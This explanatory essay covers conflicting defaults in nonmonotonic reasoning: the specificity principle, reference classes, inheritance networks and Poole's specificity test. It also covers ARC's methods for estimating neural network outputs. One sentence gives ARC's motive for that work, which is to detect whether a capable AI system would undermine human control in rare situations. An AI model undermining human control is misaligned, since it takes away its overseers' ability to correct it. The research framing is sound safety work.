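# Specificity and reference classes: choosing among conflicting defaults

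## What it means for defaults to conflict

A default is a rule that normally holds but allows exceptions, such as "birds fly". Everyday reasoning, medical diagnosis and law all rely on defaults. Two defaults conflict when they give opposite answers about the same case. Because penguins are birds, "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" conflict about any penguin. The usual remedy is the specificity principle, which favours the default about the narrower class, in this case penguins. Philosophers of probability face a similar problem with statistics, since a person or an animal belongs to many groups at once and the rate of whatever is in question differs between them. A newer version of the problem comes from research on neural networks, where a rough calculation and a finer one can give different figures for the same quantity. The specificity principle does not obviously resolve the conflicts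 in statistics or neural networks.

### Tweety, Flint and a random network

Suppose someone knows only that Tweety is a bird. Birds usually fly, so it is sensible to conclude that Tweety flies. Then they learn that Tweety is a penguin. The first argument can still be made, because penguins are birds, but the rule that penguins usually do not fly now supports the opposite conclusion. In the version of this example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), the rule that penguins are birds has no exceptions, while both rules about flying have some. Every penguin is a bird and many birds are not penguins, so the penguin rule has the narrower condition, and the conclusion is that Tweety does not fly. The rule that birds usually fly still applies to sparrows.

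Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives a similar case with numbers. Five per cent of dogs have fleas, so with no other information, the probability that a neighbour's dog, Flint, has fleas is 0.05. This step from the observed frequency in a group to a probability for one of its members is called direct inference, and the group is called the reference class. But Flint is a dachshund. If two per cent of dachshunds had fleas (an invented figure), the same step would give 0.02, and the probability cannot be both. Flint is also small and brown, and small dogs and brown dogs may have flea rates of their own. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which a reliable frequency is available, which here means dachshunds. Thorn notes that this advice closely resembles the specificity principle.

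A neural network is a function built in layers out of units called neurons. In the networks discussed here, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the results. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Over random inputs, each neuron in the last layer has some average output. The usual way to find that average is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead estimate it from the weights, without running the network on any input. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since opened the problem to the public in a contest with the platform AIcrowd. ARC would eventually like to know whether a highly intelligent AI system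 would undermine human control in some unusual situation, and running such a system on a huge number of inputs may not be a reliable way to find out.

AIcrowd's *Algorithm Ideas*, a guide for contestants, describes mean propagation and covariance propagation. Mean propagation computes an average and a variance (a measure of spread) for each neuron, layer by layer, and treats the neurons as independent. Covariance propagation also computes a covariance for every pair of neurons, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. These covariances affect a neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1, and outputs 0 whenever the sum is negative. If the inputs are independent, its average output is about 0.56. If their covariance is 0.5, the sum varies more. Positive sums are then larger on average, while negative sums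 still give 0, so the average output rises to about 0.69. In a deep network, as AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* explains, these dependencies build up from layer to layer and the assumption of independence no longer holds.

Mean squared error measures how inaccurate a set of estimates is by averaging the squared differences between estimate and truth. AIcrowd's *Scoring Model* gives an example in which three neurons have true averages of 0.42, 0.38 and 0.51. The estimates 0.40, 0.35 and 0.55 miss by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, so the mean squared error is about 0.00097. On 100 random networks, each with eight layers of 256 neurons, mean propagation had a mean squared error of about 0.00075. Covariance propagation reduced this to about 0.000037, a twentieth as much, but used roughly 150 times the arithmetic. Estimating zero for every neuron gives an error of about 0.83, so mean propagation is already a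 good method, even though it is the coarser of the two. It resembles the default "birds fly", which is a dependable rule that more specific information can correct.

### Arguments that new information can defeat

The premises "every penguin is a bird" and "Tweety is a penguin" entail that Tweety is a bird. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic because whatever follows from a set of premises also follows from any larger set that includes them. Reasoning from defaults is nonmonotonic. "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly" support the conclusion that Tweety flies, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" removes that conclusion, even though the first two premises are still true. Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, treated conclusions reached by default as beliefs that later observations may modify or overturn.

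An argument of this sort is defeasible, which means that it supports its conclusion until further information defeats it. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, distinguishes such arguments from deductive ones by what the reasoner has to give up. Someone who has seen a number of swans, all of them white, has a reason to think that all swans are white. If a black swan then turns up in Australia, that person has to withdraw the conclusion but can still believe that the earlier swans were white. With a deductive argument, anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise.

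Pollock also distinguishes information that counts against a conclusion from information that counts against the step leading to it. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and Simon, who is very reliable, replies that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's reply removes a reason for believing Herbert's report but gives no evidence about the colour of swans. By contrast, the fact that Tweety is a penguin counts against the conclusion that Tweety flies, because it supports the opposite conclusion. The covariances in a network do some of each, since they show that the neurons are not independent and also supply a different number.

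Defaults conflict when defeasible arguments support opposite conclusions about the same case. Both rules can be true, as "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are, and so can both statistics about fleas. They conflict only when someone applies them to the same animal. A default can also be defeated without conflicting with another default. If somebody watches Tweety take off, the observation settles whether Tweety flies, and nobody needs a principle for ranking the rules.

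Defaults and statistics also differ in meaning, so carrying results from one to the other calls for some caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* draws on work by Asher and Pelletier, who argued that a sentence such as "birds fly" can be true even when most or all members of the kind don't conform to it. On that view, "birds fly" could remain true after a freak accident left only flightless birds alive, even though the frequency of flight among living birds would have fallen to zero.

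Mathematics also has defeasible arguments. A heuristic argument supports an estimate of a quantity without proving it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study heuristic arguments that use a particular default, which is to estimate the average of a product as the product of the averages until an argument shows a connection. Mathematicians often reason this way informally, and the paper poses the open problem of making such reasoning formal. One of its examples is pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. A random number up to a million is prime with probability of roughly 1 in 14, so if the primality of *x* is presumed independent of the primality of *x* + 1, the estimate is about 5,200 such pairs below a million. There is exactly one, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime. This argument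 defeats the estimate much as "Tweety is a penguin" defeats "Tweety flies", except that the definition of a prime already determined the answer.

### Three senses of "more specific"

People use "more specific" for at least three relations: one class may lie inside another, one body of evidence may include another, and one calculation may be more detailed than another.

One class is more specific than another when all its members belong to the other but the reverse does not hold, as with penguins and birds. Many pairs of classes are incomparable, meaning that specificity cannot rank them. Brown dogs and dachshunds, for example, overlap, but neither class contains the other. When two classes can be ranked, anyone who knows their members can check the ranking without considering how reliable the associated rules or statistics are.

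Having more evidence is easy to confuse with having a narrower class, because in Tweety's case the two go together. Someone who knows that Tweety is a bird and a penguin has all the evidence of someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird, plus one more fact, which also places Tweety in a narrower class. But evidence can grow while the class stays the same. Simon's remark about Herbert is new evidence, but it doesn't put any swan into a narrower class. A vet who examines another thousand dogs learns more about dogs, but the reference class is still dogs. Also, the evidence about a narrower class need not include the evidence about the broader one. Suppose the two per cent for dachshunds came from a survey of fifty dachshunds, and the five per cent for dogs came from a separate survey of five thousand dogs. The narrower figure then rests on a single dachshund with fleas. Someone who relies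 on it alone ignores five thousand observations, some of them quite possibly of dachshunds.

The two network calculations fit neither description, because both start from the same weights, so neither has more evidence, and both concern a single network, so there is no wider and narrower group. They differ in how much of the available information they use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on nonmonotonic logic makes a similar distinction between withdrawing a conclusion because of new information and withdrawing it because further analysis of the old information has exposed an inconsistency. According to the entry, most scholarly attention has gone to the first kind of withdrawal. The consecutive primes and the covariances are closer to the second kind.

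Levels of detail do nest in their own way. Covariance propagation tracks everything that mean propagation tracks, plus how pairs of neurons vary together, and Wu and colleagues go further, with versions that track how three or four neurons vary together. This nesting does not give the finer calculation priority for the same reason as the penguin rule, because nesting by itself does not make a calculation more accurate. The evidence that the finer calculation is more accurate here is statistical, since the twentyfold improvement is an average over 100 networks with random weights. Expecting a similar gain on the next network is itself a direct inference, with random networks of that width and depth as the reference class. A network trained for a task belongs to a different class. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method would need adapting for trained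 networks, because particular connections among many neurons, which it can safely neglect in a random network, may become much more important.

The advice to "prefer the more specific" therefore has a clear meaning for classes, whether or not it is good advice. For bodies of evidence and calculations, anyone who offers it has to explain what it means and then give a separate reason to follow it.

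### Override, suspend judgement or combine

When two defaults conflict, one option is to let the more specific default override the other entirely. Another is to suspend judgement while the conflict lasts. A third is to combine them, giving each some weight in a single estimate.

Each answer has a case that suits it. Overriding is clearly right for Tweety. Suspending judgement suits an example of Pollock's, in which two reliable people come into a windowless room and one says it is raining while the other says it is not. Pollock holds that a listener with nothing else to go on should form no belief about the weather. Combining seems best for the fifty dachshunds, where a figure between two and five per cent makes some use of both surveys. Christiano and colleagues want something similar for mathematics. If Alice gives a reason to think a statement is true and Bob gives a reason to think it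 is false, they want a way to reach a best guess that takes both reasons into account. Combining appeals to people who work with numbers partly because probabilities, unlike yes-or-no conclusions, leave room for compromise.

The answers diverge outside the simple cases. When neither class contains the other, neither default is more specific, so neither overrides the other. We can then either draw no conclusion or combine the two in some way. When the more specific figure comes from very few observations, preferring it can make the estimate less accurate. Adding detail to a calculation can also make the estimate worse, as Wu and colleagues found in narrow networks.

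Anyone choosing a reference class must also decide how far to narrow it. The narrowest class that contains Flint contains only Flint, so the frequency of fleas in it is either zero or one hundred per cent, and no one can tell which without examining the dog. For a network, the most detailed calculation is the exact one, which typically takes too much computation to carry out.

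## How inheritance networks prefer the more specific rule

The specificity principle took its most exact form in artificial intelligence, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s stored everyday knowledge in diagrams of classes called inheritance networks. A program would trace which classes an individual belonged to and assign it their usual properties. These networks are the best argument for letting the structure of classes settle a conflict, because a program can rank two rules by following arrows in the diagram, without statistics such as how many birds fly.

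*An Analysis of Defeasible Inheritance Systems* (Gabbay and Schlechta, 2010) defines an inheritance network as a finite set of nodes joined by two kinds of arrow, with no loops. A node stands for a class, such as penguins, or an individual, such as Tweety. The "is a" arrow *penguin* → *bird* means that penguins are normally birds. The "is not a" arrow *penguin* ↛ *flier* means that penguins are normally not fliers. A path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way, with an "is not a" arrow allowed only at the end. Each path amounts to a defeasible argument. A network often contains paths to opposite conclusions, so a theory of inheritance has to settle which paths to accept.

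### Why counting links fails

Early systems usually accepted the conclusion reached by the shortest path from the individual. This works when the network is a tree, because each class then has only one class directly above it. There is only one route upwards, and the nearest class on it is also the most specific.

Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, in *A Clash of Intuitions*, explain what goes wrong in other networks with an elephant named Clyde. Elephants are normally grey. Royal elephants are elephants but are normally not grey, and Clyde is a royal elephant. Two paths run from Clyde to a colour:

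- Clyde → royal elephant ↛ grey (two links)
- Clyde → royal elephant → elephant → grey (three links)

The shorter path gives the right answer. Now suppose someone adds the link Clyde → elephant, which is true but redundant because the network already implied it. This creates a new path, Clyde → elephant → grey, which also has two links, so the shortest-path rule yields a tie. If the network also puts a class between Clyde and royal elephants, such as the royal elephants of a particular court, the correct path grows to three links while the mistaken one still has two. A program that counts links would then conclude that Clyde is grey, although the network contains no new information about the colour of elephants. The length of a path depends partly on how many classes and redundant links the network's author happened to draw.

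### Touretzky's inferential distance

The computer scientist David Touretzky proposed a remedy, inferential distance, which compares the two classes with each other instead of measuring how far each is from the individual. One class counts as a subclass of another if a path leads from the first to the second. Etherington's *More On Inheritance Hierarchies with Exceptions* gives a simplified version of the rule. Suppose an individual could inherit a property through one class and the opposite property through another. If only one of the classes is a subclass of the other, the individual inherits from that subclass. Otherwise, it inherits neither property.

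For Clyde, the two classes are elephants and royal elephants. A path leads from royal elephants to elephants and none leads back, so Clyde is not grey. The redundant link makes no difference, because the rule never uses the distance from Clyde to either class.

Etherington's main example has an exception within an exception. Molluscs normally have shells. Cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, are molluscs but normally have no shell. Nautiluses are cephalopods and do have shells, and Fred is a nautilus. Three paths connect Fred to the question of shells:

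- Fred → nautilus → shell-bearer
- Fred → nautilus → cephalopod ↛ shell-bearer
- Fred → nautilus → cephalopod → mollusc → shell-bearer

Nautiluses are a subclass of cephalopods, so the rule that nautiluses have shells overrides the rule that cephalopods don't, and Fred, a nautilus, has a shell. For a cephalopod not known to be a nautilus, only the cephalopod and mollusc rules apply. Cephalopods are a subclass of molluscs, so the cephalopod rule overrides the mollusc rule and the animal has no shell. A snail follows the mollusc rule and has a shell. Counting paths for and against would also give Fred a shell, by two to one, but would leave the other cephalopods with a tie.

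Touretzky and colleagues defend the preference by arguing that claims about a subclass can take account of exceptional cases. Another argument starts from a principle that Rintanen's *On Specificity in Default Logic* takes from Geffner and Pearl: a default should apply when its condition is all that someone knows about a case. Every penguin is a bird, so if the bird rule defeated or tied with the penguin rule, the penguin rule would never yield a conclusion. If the penguin rule prevails, it applies to penguins and the bird rule still applies to other birds. Anyone who accepts both rules therefore has a good reason to let the narrower one prevail, however many penguins there are. Inferential distance does not settle Touretzky and colleagues' other standard example, Nixon, who belongs to two classes with opposite defaults, neither of which contains the other.

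### Preemption and its two versions

When the path through royal elephants defeats the path through elephants, Touretzky and colleagues say that it preempts the other path. Theorists disagree about when one path may preempt another. Suppose that Clyde is an African elephant as well as a royal one, and that the network has these links:

- Clyde → royal elephant → elephant → grey
- Clyde → African elephant → elephant → grey
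- royal elephant ↛ grey

Touretzky's original theory uses on-path preemption, which requires the narrower class to lie on the route that the losing path takes. The losing path then contains a redundant link that skips over that class, as the direct link from Clyde to elephant skipped over royal elephants. The route through African elephants has no such link, because royal elephants do not lie on it. The path through royal elephants therefore does not preempt the path through African elephants, and Clyde's colour remains undecided.

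Erik Sandewall argued in 1986 that this is too strict and proposed off-path preemption, which requires only that royal elephants be a subclass of elephants. The network has no separate rule about the colour of African elephants, which are grey only because elephants are. The rule about royal elephants overrides the rule about elephants, so being African gives no further reason to think Clyde grey.

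Touretzky and colleagues answer with a network of the same shape. Marines and chaplains are typically men, and most men drink beer, but chaplains typically do not. George is a marine chaplain. Off-path preemption implies that George does not drink beer, but they are much less sure of this conclusion. They say the network leaves out the rate of beer drinking among marines. If that rate is far higher than the rate of abstention among chaplains, it would be better to assume that George drinks beer.

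Since the two networks differ only in their labels, any method that uses only the links must treat Clyde and George alike. Readers see a difference because they already have beliefs about the classes. They have no reason to think African elephants unusual in colour, but they may well suspect that marines drink more than other men. Touretzky and colleagues note that a direct link from marines to beer drinkers could record this suspicion. The link would add nothing about marines in general, whom the network already classes as beer drinkers, but it would count as extra evidence about George. It would also put marines in direct conflict with chaplains, and neither class is a subclass of the other. Sandewall (2010), in *Defeasible Inheritance with Doubt Index and its Axiomatic Characterization*, holds that a network must be as complete about exceptions as its purpose requires, because no method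 of inference can make up for exceptions its author left out. On that view, the doubt about George is a reason to add the missing link rather than to reject off-path preemption. This seems the better position, but it demands a lot of whoever builds the network.

A program must also work out preemption separately for each class. Gabbay and Schlechta show this with an abstract diagram, and a colony of Antarctic birds can illustrate it. The colony's birds are normally penguins, so they normally do not fly. A few of them are skuas, which the network lists as members of the colony but not as penguins. If a program passed its conclusion about the colony down to every subclass, it would wrongly conclude that the skuas do not fly. Gabbay and Schlechta therefore build paths upwards from the class in question. The path from the skuas through penguins is blocked, so the rule that birds fly applies to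 them.

Class structure cannot settle some conflicts. Gabbay and Schlechta give the example of Tweety, a dead bird. Tweety will not fly, but specificity cannot explain why, because dead things are not a subclass of birds. Being dead overrides being a bird because death is a powerful cause. Traditional networks cannot represent the strength of causes, although an author can add a node for dead birds. Sandewall describes a park where most of the birds are doves. Most doves are grey, but about half the birds in this park are white. We should therefore conclude neither that the park's birds are normally grey nor that they are normally not grey. A network cannot do this if it can cancel a conclusion only by asserting the opposite, so Sandewall adds a separate link that only blocks the inference.

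Sandewall also gives each link a number for how common exceptions are, because longer chains are less reliable. If each link holds in 90 per cent of cases and the exceptions are evenly spread, a seven-link chain supports its conclusion in only about 48 per cent. Sandewall therefore limits how much doubt can build up along a chain. Inferential distance ranks competing paths but has no such limit.

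### Specificity in default logic

Reiter's default logic covers far more than networks of classes, but it does not by itself prefer the penguin rule. Its simplest defaults, known as normal defaults, have the form "if A is known, and B is consistent with everything else believed, conclude B". Applying defaults until no more can apply produces a set of beliefs called an extension. Rintanen works through Tweety's case. From "Tweety is a penguin", one default gives "Tweety is a bird". If the bird default is applied next, it adds "Tweety flies", which blocks the penguin default because its conclusion would be inconsistent with that belief. If the penguin default is applied first, it blocks the bird default in the same way. This gives two extensions, so a cautious reasoner who accepts only what both contain reaches no conclusion about whether Tweety flies. The logic does not prefer either extension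 because it checks conclusions for consistency without comparing the conditions "penguin" and "bird".

Reiter and Criscuolo proposed writing the exception into the broader rule. The bird default then becomes "if Tweety is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that Tweety flies and is not a penguin, conclude that Tweety flies". Such a default is called semi-normal because its consistency check covers more than its conclusion. The revised rule cannot apply to a known penguin, so only the extension in which Tweety does not fly remains. But the rule needs further exceptions for ostriches, kiwis and every other kind of flightless bird.

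The alternative is to leave the defaults as they are and rank them. Rintanen derives the ranking from the principle that a default should apply when its condition is the only evidence. If we know only that something is a penguin, the bird default could block the penguin default, so the bird default gets lower priority. Rintanen proves that such rankings reproduce an existing theory of inheritance for networks about a single individual in which every link between classes allows exceptions.

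Outside such networks, a fixed ranking can fail. Rintanen's counterexample contains two separate copies of the penguin problem, each with its own narrow class and exception. Suppose we know that an individual belongs to the first narrow class and that, if the first exception fails, the individual belongs to the second narrow class. The right answer then requires the first exception to have priority over the second. If the two copies swap roles, the right answer requires the opposite order. No single ranking works for both sets of facts, even though the defaults are the same.

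Etherington connected the two approaches by translating Touretzky's networks into normal defaults. He then proved that all the facts about individuals that inferential distance yields lie within a single extension, leaving aside one special type of link. Inferential distance therefore only narrows a choice that default logic leaves open. Stein's *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance* separates the two stages explicitly. The network first defines the possible unambiguous interpretations, and a definition of specificity then selects the preferred ones, so changing that definition changes only which interpretations are preferred.

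The narrower approach also requires much less computation. For default logic in general, no procedure can reliably confirm even the conclusions that do follow. For Touretzky's networks, Etherington describes a preparatory step that adds redundant links. In the worst case, the number of added links is proportional to the square of the number of nodes. After that, the time needed to answer a question grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but a program must repeat the preparation whenever the network changes.

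The amount of computation needed depends on how a theory defines an acceptable path. Gabbay and Schlechta cite a 1989 result that "double chaining", which places conditions on both the beginning and the end of a path, is intractable. This means that the computation can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Their own definition is easier to compute because a program need not store the whole path to each class, as on-path preemption requires. To decide whether *x* is a *y*, the program finds the classes that *x* can reach and that link directly to *y*, discards any that a narrower class contradicts, and checks whether the rest agree.

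### Small sets of exceptions

Inheritance makes sense only if subclasses normally resemble the classes that contain them. Schlechta (2019), in *Homogenousness and Specificity*, calls this assumption homogenousness and treats it as a default that can itself have exceptions. *Truth and Knowledge* (2021) argues that without such an assumption, it is hard to see why a property that is normal in a class should also be normal in a subclass. Specificity is then a way to choose which exceptions to homogenousness to allow.

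Schlechta starts from a notion of a "small" part of a class. Any part of a small part is small, two small parts together are still small, and whatever is small within a class is also small within any larger class. "Birds normally fly" then means that the birds that do not fly are a small part of all birds. From these assumptions Schlechta proves that when a class and its subclass have conflicting defaults, the subclass must be a small part of the class. For penguins the proof has three steps:

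1. The penguins that do not fly are all among the birds that do not fly, and those are a small part of birds.
2. The penguins that do fly are a small part of penguins, and so also a small part of birds.
3. All penguins fall into one of these two groups, so penguins as a whole are a small part of birds.

The argument also works with numbers. If "normally" means "in at least 90 per cent of cases", then at most a tenth of birds do not fly and at least nine-tenths of penguins do not, so penguins make up at most a ninth of all birds. If "normally" meant just "more than half the time", the same calculation would show only that there are fewer penguins than birds. The proof works only if "normally" is strong enough that small groups stay small when combined.

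In the last step, Tweety has to be an exception to either the bird rule or the penguin rule. Because penguins are a small part of birds, any group of penguins is a smaller part of birds than of penguins. Fifty penguins, for example, are a quarter of 200 penguins but only half a per cent of 10,000 birds. Schlechta holds that smaller sets of exceptions are more tolerable, so Tweety should count as an unusual bird and an ordinary penguin. The difference in size follows mathematically, but preferring the smaller exception is a further principle. It rests on homogenousness, which Schlechta describes as a hypothesis about the world and about how well our concepts fit it. The justification is therefore weaker for arbitrary classes, whose members may have little in common.

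### Whether people follow specificity

Researchers in this field mostly relied on their own intuitions about the right answers. Vladimir Lifschitz's 1989 list of 25 benchmark problems for future systems included one in which animals normally do not fly, birds do and ostriches do not. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, tested 80 psychology students on four simpler problems from the list. In one version, electric drills are normally kept in a cabinet, but one of two drills is on the workbench. The students had to say where the other drill was, and the benchmark answer was the cabinet. Across the four problems, students gave the benchmark answer 58.5 per cent of the time and "can't tell" 17.6 per cent of the time. They gave fewer benchmark answers when the two objects had more in common. The results show that people do not always apply even a single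 default, although none of the four problems involves a conflict between a class and a subclass.

Ford (2005), in *On Using Human Nonmonotonic Reasoning to Inform Artificial Systems*, reports experiments that do test specificity. Ford points out that Tweety is a poor test because people already know that penguins do not fly, so Ford and Billington used invented plants and animals. Their 19 university students had no trouble when the rules did not conflict. All 19 concluded that Garffi probably grows in a desert after being told that Garffi is a zillo, that all zillos are small plants and that small plants usually grow in deserts. On problems with the same structure as Tweety's, only 7 of 19 students in one study and 2 of 12 in another gave the answer given by the more specific rule. On a problem with an extra step, 6 of 19 students gave that answer.

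The samples were small, but the students' explanations help account for the low figures. Some would not draw any conclusion from conflicting rules. Others counted the paths on each side, sometimes including paths that did not exist, or favoured whichever argument contained the word "all". Elio and Pelletier have argued that ordinary people's answers should define correct default reasoning. Ford rejects this because many answers rested on plain mistakes. Ford's evidence of those mistakes is persuasive, since a premise that begins with "all" does not by itself make an argument stronger.

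The people who chose the penguin-style answer often had a reason that did not mention specificity. They noticed that even if all penguins are birds and birds usually fly, it is possible that no penguin flies, whereas the rule that penguins usually do not fly cannot be true if every penguin flies. Ford tested this insight separately with questions about groups of friends, paired with a question in which the conclusion does follow: if Mary's friends are usually Ann's friends, and all of Ann's friends are Sue's, then Mary's friends are usually Sue's too. Four of 17 undergraduates and 7 of 10 postgraduates and academics answered both kinds of question correctly. They tended to favour the narrower rule in problems like Tweety's, while the others were inconsistent.

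The same reasoning can apply where neither class contains the other. Suppose night nurses usually do not vote, and all members of a tennis club live in a town whose residents usually vote. For a night nurse who belongs to the club, the rule about nurses applies directly, while the rule about residents could hold even if no club member ever voted. In the three studies in Ford's *Human nonmonotonic reasoning*, some people drew rational conclusions of this kind in problems where specificity would have led them to answer "can't tell". Ford suggests that the logical strength of the arguments matters more than specificity, and that specificity gives the right answer about penguins because the more specific rule there also provides the stronger argument.

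## Comparing whole arguments for specificity

Inheritance networks rank one class against another, but many conclusions depend on several rules and facts together, so comparing the rules one at a time can mislead. Suppose that emus are usually shy, and that emus that are birds are usually not shy. Every emu is a bird, so both rules describe the same animals and neither deserves priority, even though the second looks more specific because its condition is longer. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2014), in *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, use a case of this form to show that we cannot rank two defaults without considering exceptionless rules such as "every emu is a bird".

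A group of rules can also conflict when no two of them do. Delgrande and Schaub give an abstract example in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, illustrated here with a party. If Ann comes, Bill usually stays away. If Carla comes, Dan usually stays away. If Ann and Carla both come, Bill or Dan usually comes too. When both women come, any two of these rules can hold, but not all three. The third rule is the most specific, so at least one of the other two has to give way, but they don't both have to. Cases like this require comparing arguments, each of which may use several defaults.

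### Poole's test

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, defined specificity for whole arguments, where an argument is a set of defaults together with the conclusion they support. A possible fact about the case activates an argument if it entails the conclusion when combined with the argument's defaults and whatever is true in every case. Roughly, argument A is more specific than argument B if every fact that activates A also activates B, but some fact activates B without activating A.

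The test has to ignore facts that entail the conclusion without the defaults. For example, "Edna does not fly" entails, without the rule about emus, that Edna does not fly, so it doesn't show how specific that rule is.

In symbols, let N be the necessary facts, such as "every emu is a bird". One argument uses the defaults D₁ to reach the conclusion c₁, and another uses D₂ to reach c₂. The sign ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". The first argument is at least as specific as the second if the following holds for every possible fact *p*, which may combine several simpler facts:

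if N ∪ D₁ ∪ {*p*} ⊨ c₁ and N ∪ D₂ ∪ {*p*} ⊭ c₁, then N ∪ D₂ ∪ {*p*} ⊨ c₂.

It is strictly more specific if this condition holds but fails when the two arguments change places.

Poole's main example is Edna the emu. Birds usually fly, emus usually do not, and every emu is a bird. Three possible facts settle the comparison:

- "Edna is a bird" activates the argument that Edna flies but not the argument that she does not. The argument for flight is therefore not at least as specific as the argument against it.
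- "Edna is an emu" activates the argument against flight. Since every emu is a bird, it activates the argument for flight as well.
- "Edna does not fly" gives the conclusion of the argument against flight, but it does so with either set of defaults, so the second part of the condition excludes it.

Any other fact that activates the argument against flight entails one of the last two. That argument is therefore strictly more specific, so the preferred conclusion is that Edna does not fly.

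Poole calls facts like "Edna is an emu" contingent and leaves them out of the comparison, because we need to consider what would follow if Edna were some other bird. If that fact were always among the premises, both arguments would be active whatever else we supposed, and we could not use the test to tell which is more specific.

The same test works for chains of defaults. University students are typically adults, adults are typically employed, and university students are typically not employed. "This person is a student" activates both the argument that the person is employed and the argument that they are not. "This person is an adult" activates only the argument for employment, so the argument against it is more specific. The result is the same whether or not the link from students to adults has exceptions.

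Poole presents the definition as an account of what inferential distance means for simple links between classes. The definition also covers rules with compound conditions, and it lets people add an exception without rewriting the general rule. For example, someone can record that emus do not fly without knowing that there is a rule about birds.

### Arguments with a defeated step

Prakken (1991), in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law*, applied Poole's test to legal rules and found that it sometimes gives the wrong answer when an argument has several steps. In one example, a wall with loose bricks normally has a maintenance deficiency, which the landlord must deal with. If the wall is near a road, loose bricks normally create a danger, which the tenant must deal with. Neither argument is strictly more specific on the test, because "there is a maintenance deficiency" activates only the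 landlord argument and "there is a danger" activates only the tenant argument.

Ronald Loui's 1987 definition favours the tenant argument because that argument starts from the bricks and the road, while the other starts from the bricks alone. Prakken thinks it is better to leave the case undecided. The tenant's duty covers dangers of every kind, including many unrelated to maintenance, so we can't assume that the lawmaker meant it as an exception to the landlord's duty. Prakken's view seems right if we are asking what the rules themselves imply, but Loui's answer is more attractive if we are asking which argument makes fuller use of the evidence.

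If we add a rule that loose bricks near a seldom-used road normally create no danger, it defeats the step from the bricks and the road to danger. The tenant argument then fails before it reaches its conclusion, and the landlord must act. Poole's formula compares only final conclusions, so, as Prakken shows, an argument that contains a defeated step can still prevail. Applying the test repeatedly fixes this, because an argument then prevails only if every argument it contains also prevails.

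Prakken also objects that Poole writes defaults as ordinary "if … then" statements, which allow inference from a false conclusion back to a false condition. Suppose Bob killed an attacker, and that by default a person who kills is guilty but a person who kills in self-defence is not. Written as ordinary statements, these two defaults and the fact of the killing entail that Bob did not act in self-defence. No lawyer would argue that way, since the self-defence rule exists for such killings. Prakken therefore uses Reiter's defaults, which allow inference from condition to conclusion but not in reverse. Even then, the repeated test can become circular when each of two arguments threatens a step in the other.

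Simari and Loui (1992), in *A mathematical treatment of defeasible reasoning and its implementation*, combined specificity with Pollock's theory of warrant in a full system of argument and defeat. Specificity ranks two arguments at a time, but warrant depends on all the arguments available, because an argument that loses to a second can recover if a third defeats the second. They also used a simpler way to exclude facts that make the defaults unnecessary, ignoring *p* if *p* and the necessary facts entail c₁ without any defaults. Wirth and Stolzenburg, who describe this as today's standard version, had not found an example in which the change affects the result.

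Testing every possible fact takes a lot of computation, because each extra simple fact doubles the number of combinations. Later researchers instead looked for signs of specificity in the rules that an argument uses. Two common signs are that an argument needs more information than its rival ("more precise") and that it needs a narrower condition ("more concise"). Edna's case illustrates the second, since "emu" is narrower than "bird". *A series of revisions of David Poole's specificity* (Wirth and Stolzenburg, 2015) illustrates the first with a visitor who hears somebody come noisily into a grandparents' house. By default, somebody at the door is the lovely grandmother, but somebody noisy is the grouchy grandfather. The argument for the grandfather needs the noise as well as the person, so it is more precise. These signs only partly replace the full test. Extra information can be redundant,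 as with the two rules about shy emus, and Stolzenburg and three colleagues showed in 2003 that a default used by neither argument can affect how Poole's test ranks them.

### Beer, wine and vodka

If one argument is more specific than a second, and the second is more specific than a third, then the first should be more specific than the third. This property is called transitivity. Wirth and Stolzenburg found that it fails for both Poole's original relation and the later versions. Researchers had assumed it for almost thirty years, and Simari and Loui had stated it as a lemma.

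Their counterexample concerns the choice of a drink. Its rules use an unnamed intermediate condition, which we can think of as a feast:

- If there is alcohol, have vodka.
- If there is alcohol and a blessing, have wine.
- If there is alcohol, a blessing and thirst, there is a feast. If there is a feast, have beer.
- Every feast has wine, without exception.

All the rules except the last are defaults, and the known facts are alcohol, a blessing and thirst. The beer argument is more specific than the wine argument, because the three facts that activate it also activate the wine argument, and so does a feast. The wine argument is more specific than the vodka argument, because alcohol and a blessing activate both, while alcohol alone activates only the vodka argument. A feast doesn't count in this comparison, because it entails wine without any default. But the beer argument is not more specific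 than the vodka argument, because a feast activates the beer argument and not the vodka argument. A feast counts here because it doesn't entail beer without a default, and it doesn't activate the vodka argument because no rule requires a feast to include alcohol.

The feast causes the trouble because it is known only through a default. Wirth and Stolzenburg therefore revised the ordering so that the test permits only facts that follow from the known facts and the exceptionless rules, without any defaults. A conclusion that needs no defaults ranks above every conclusion that needs them. Otherwise, one argument is at least as specific as another if every permitted set of facts that activates the first also activates the second. This ordering is transitive because if every set that activates one argument activates a second, and every set that activates the second activates a third, then every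 set that activates the first activates the third. The revised ordering puts beer before wine and wine before vodka, and so also beer before vodka.

The change also fixes a problem that Poole noticed in 1985. The argument that Edna does not fly is more specific than its rival, and so is the argument that the student is unemployed. One would expect the combined argument for both conclusions to be more specific than the combined argument for their opposites. On the original test it is not, because "Edna does not fly and this person is a student" activates the first combined argument without activating the second. The revised ordering excludes that supposition, because it is known only by default that Edna does not fly, and it ranks the combined arguments as expected.

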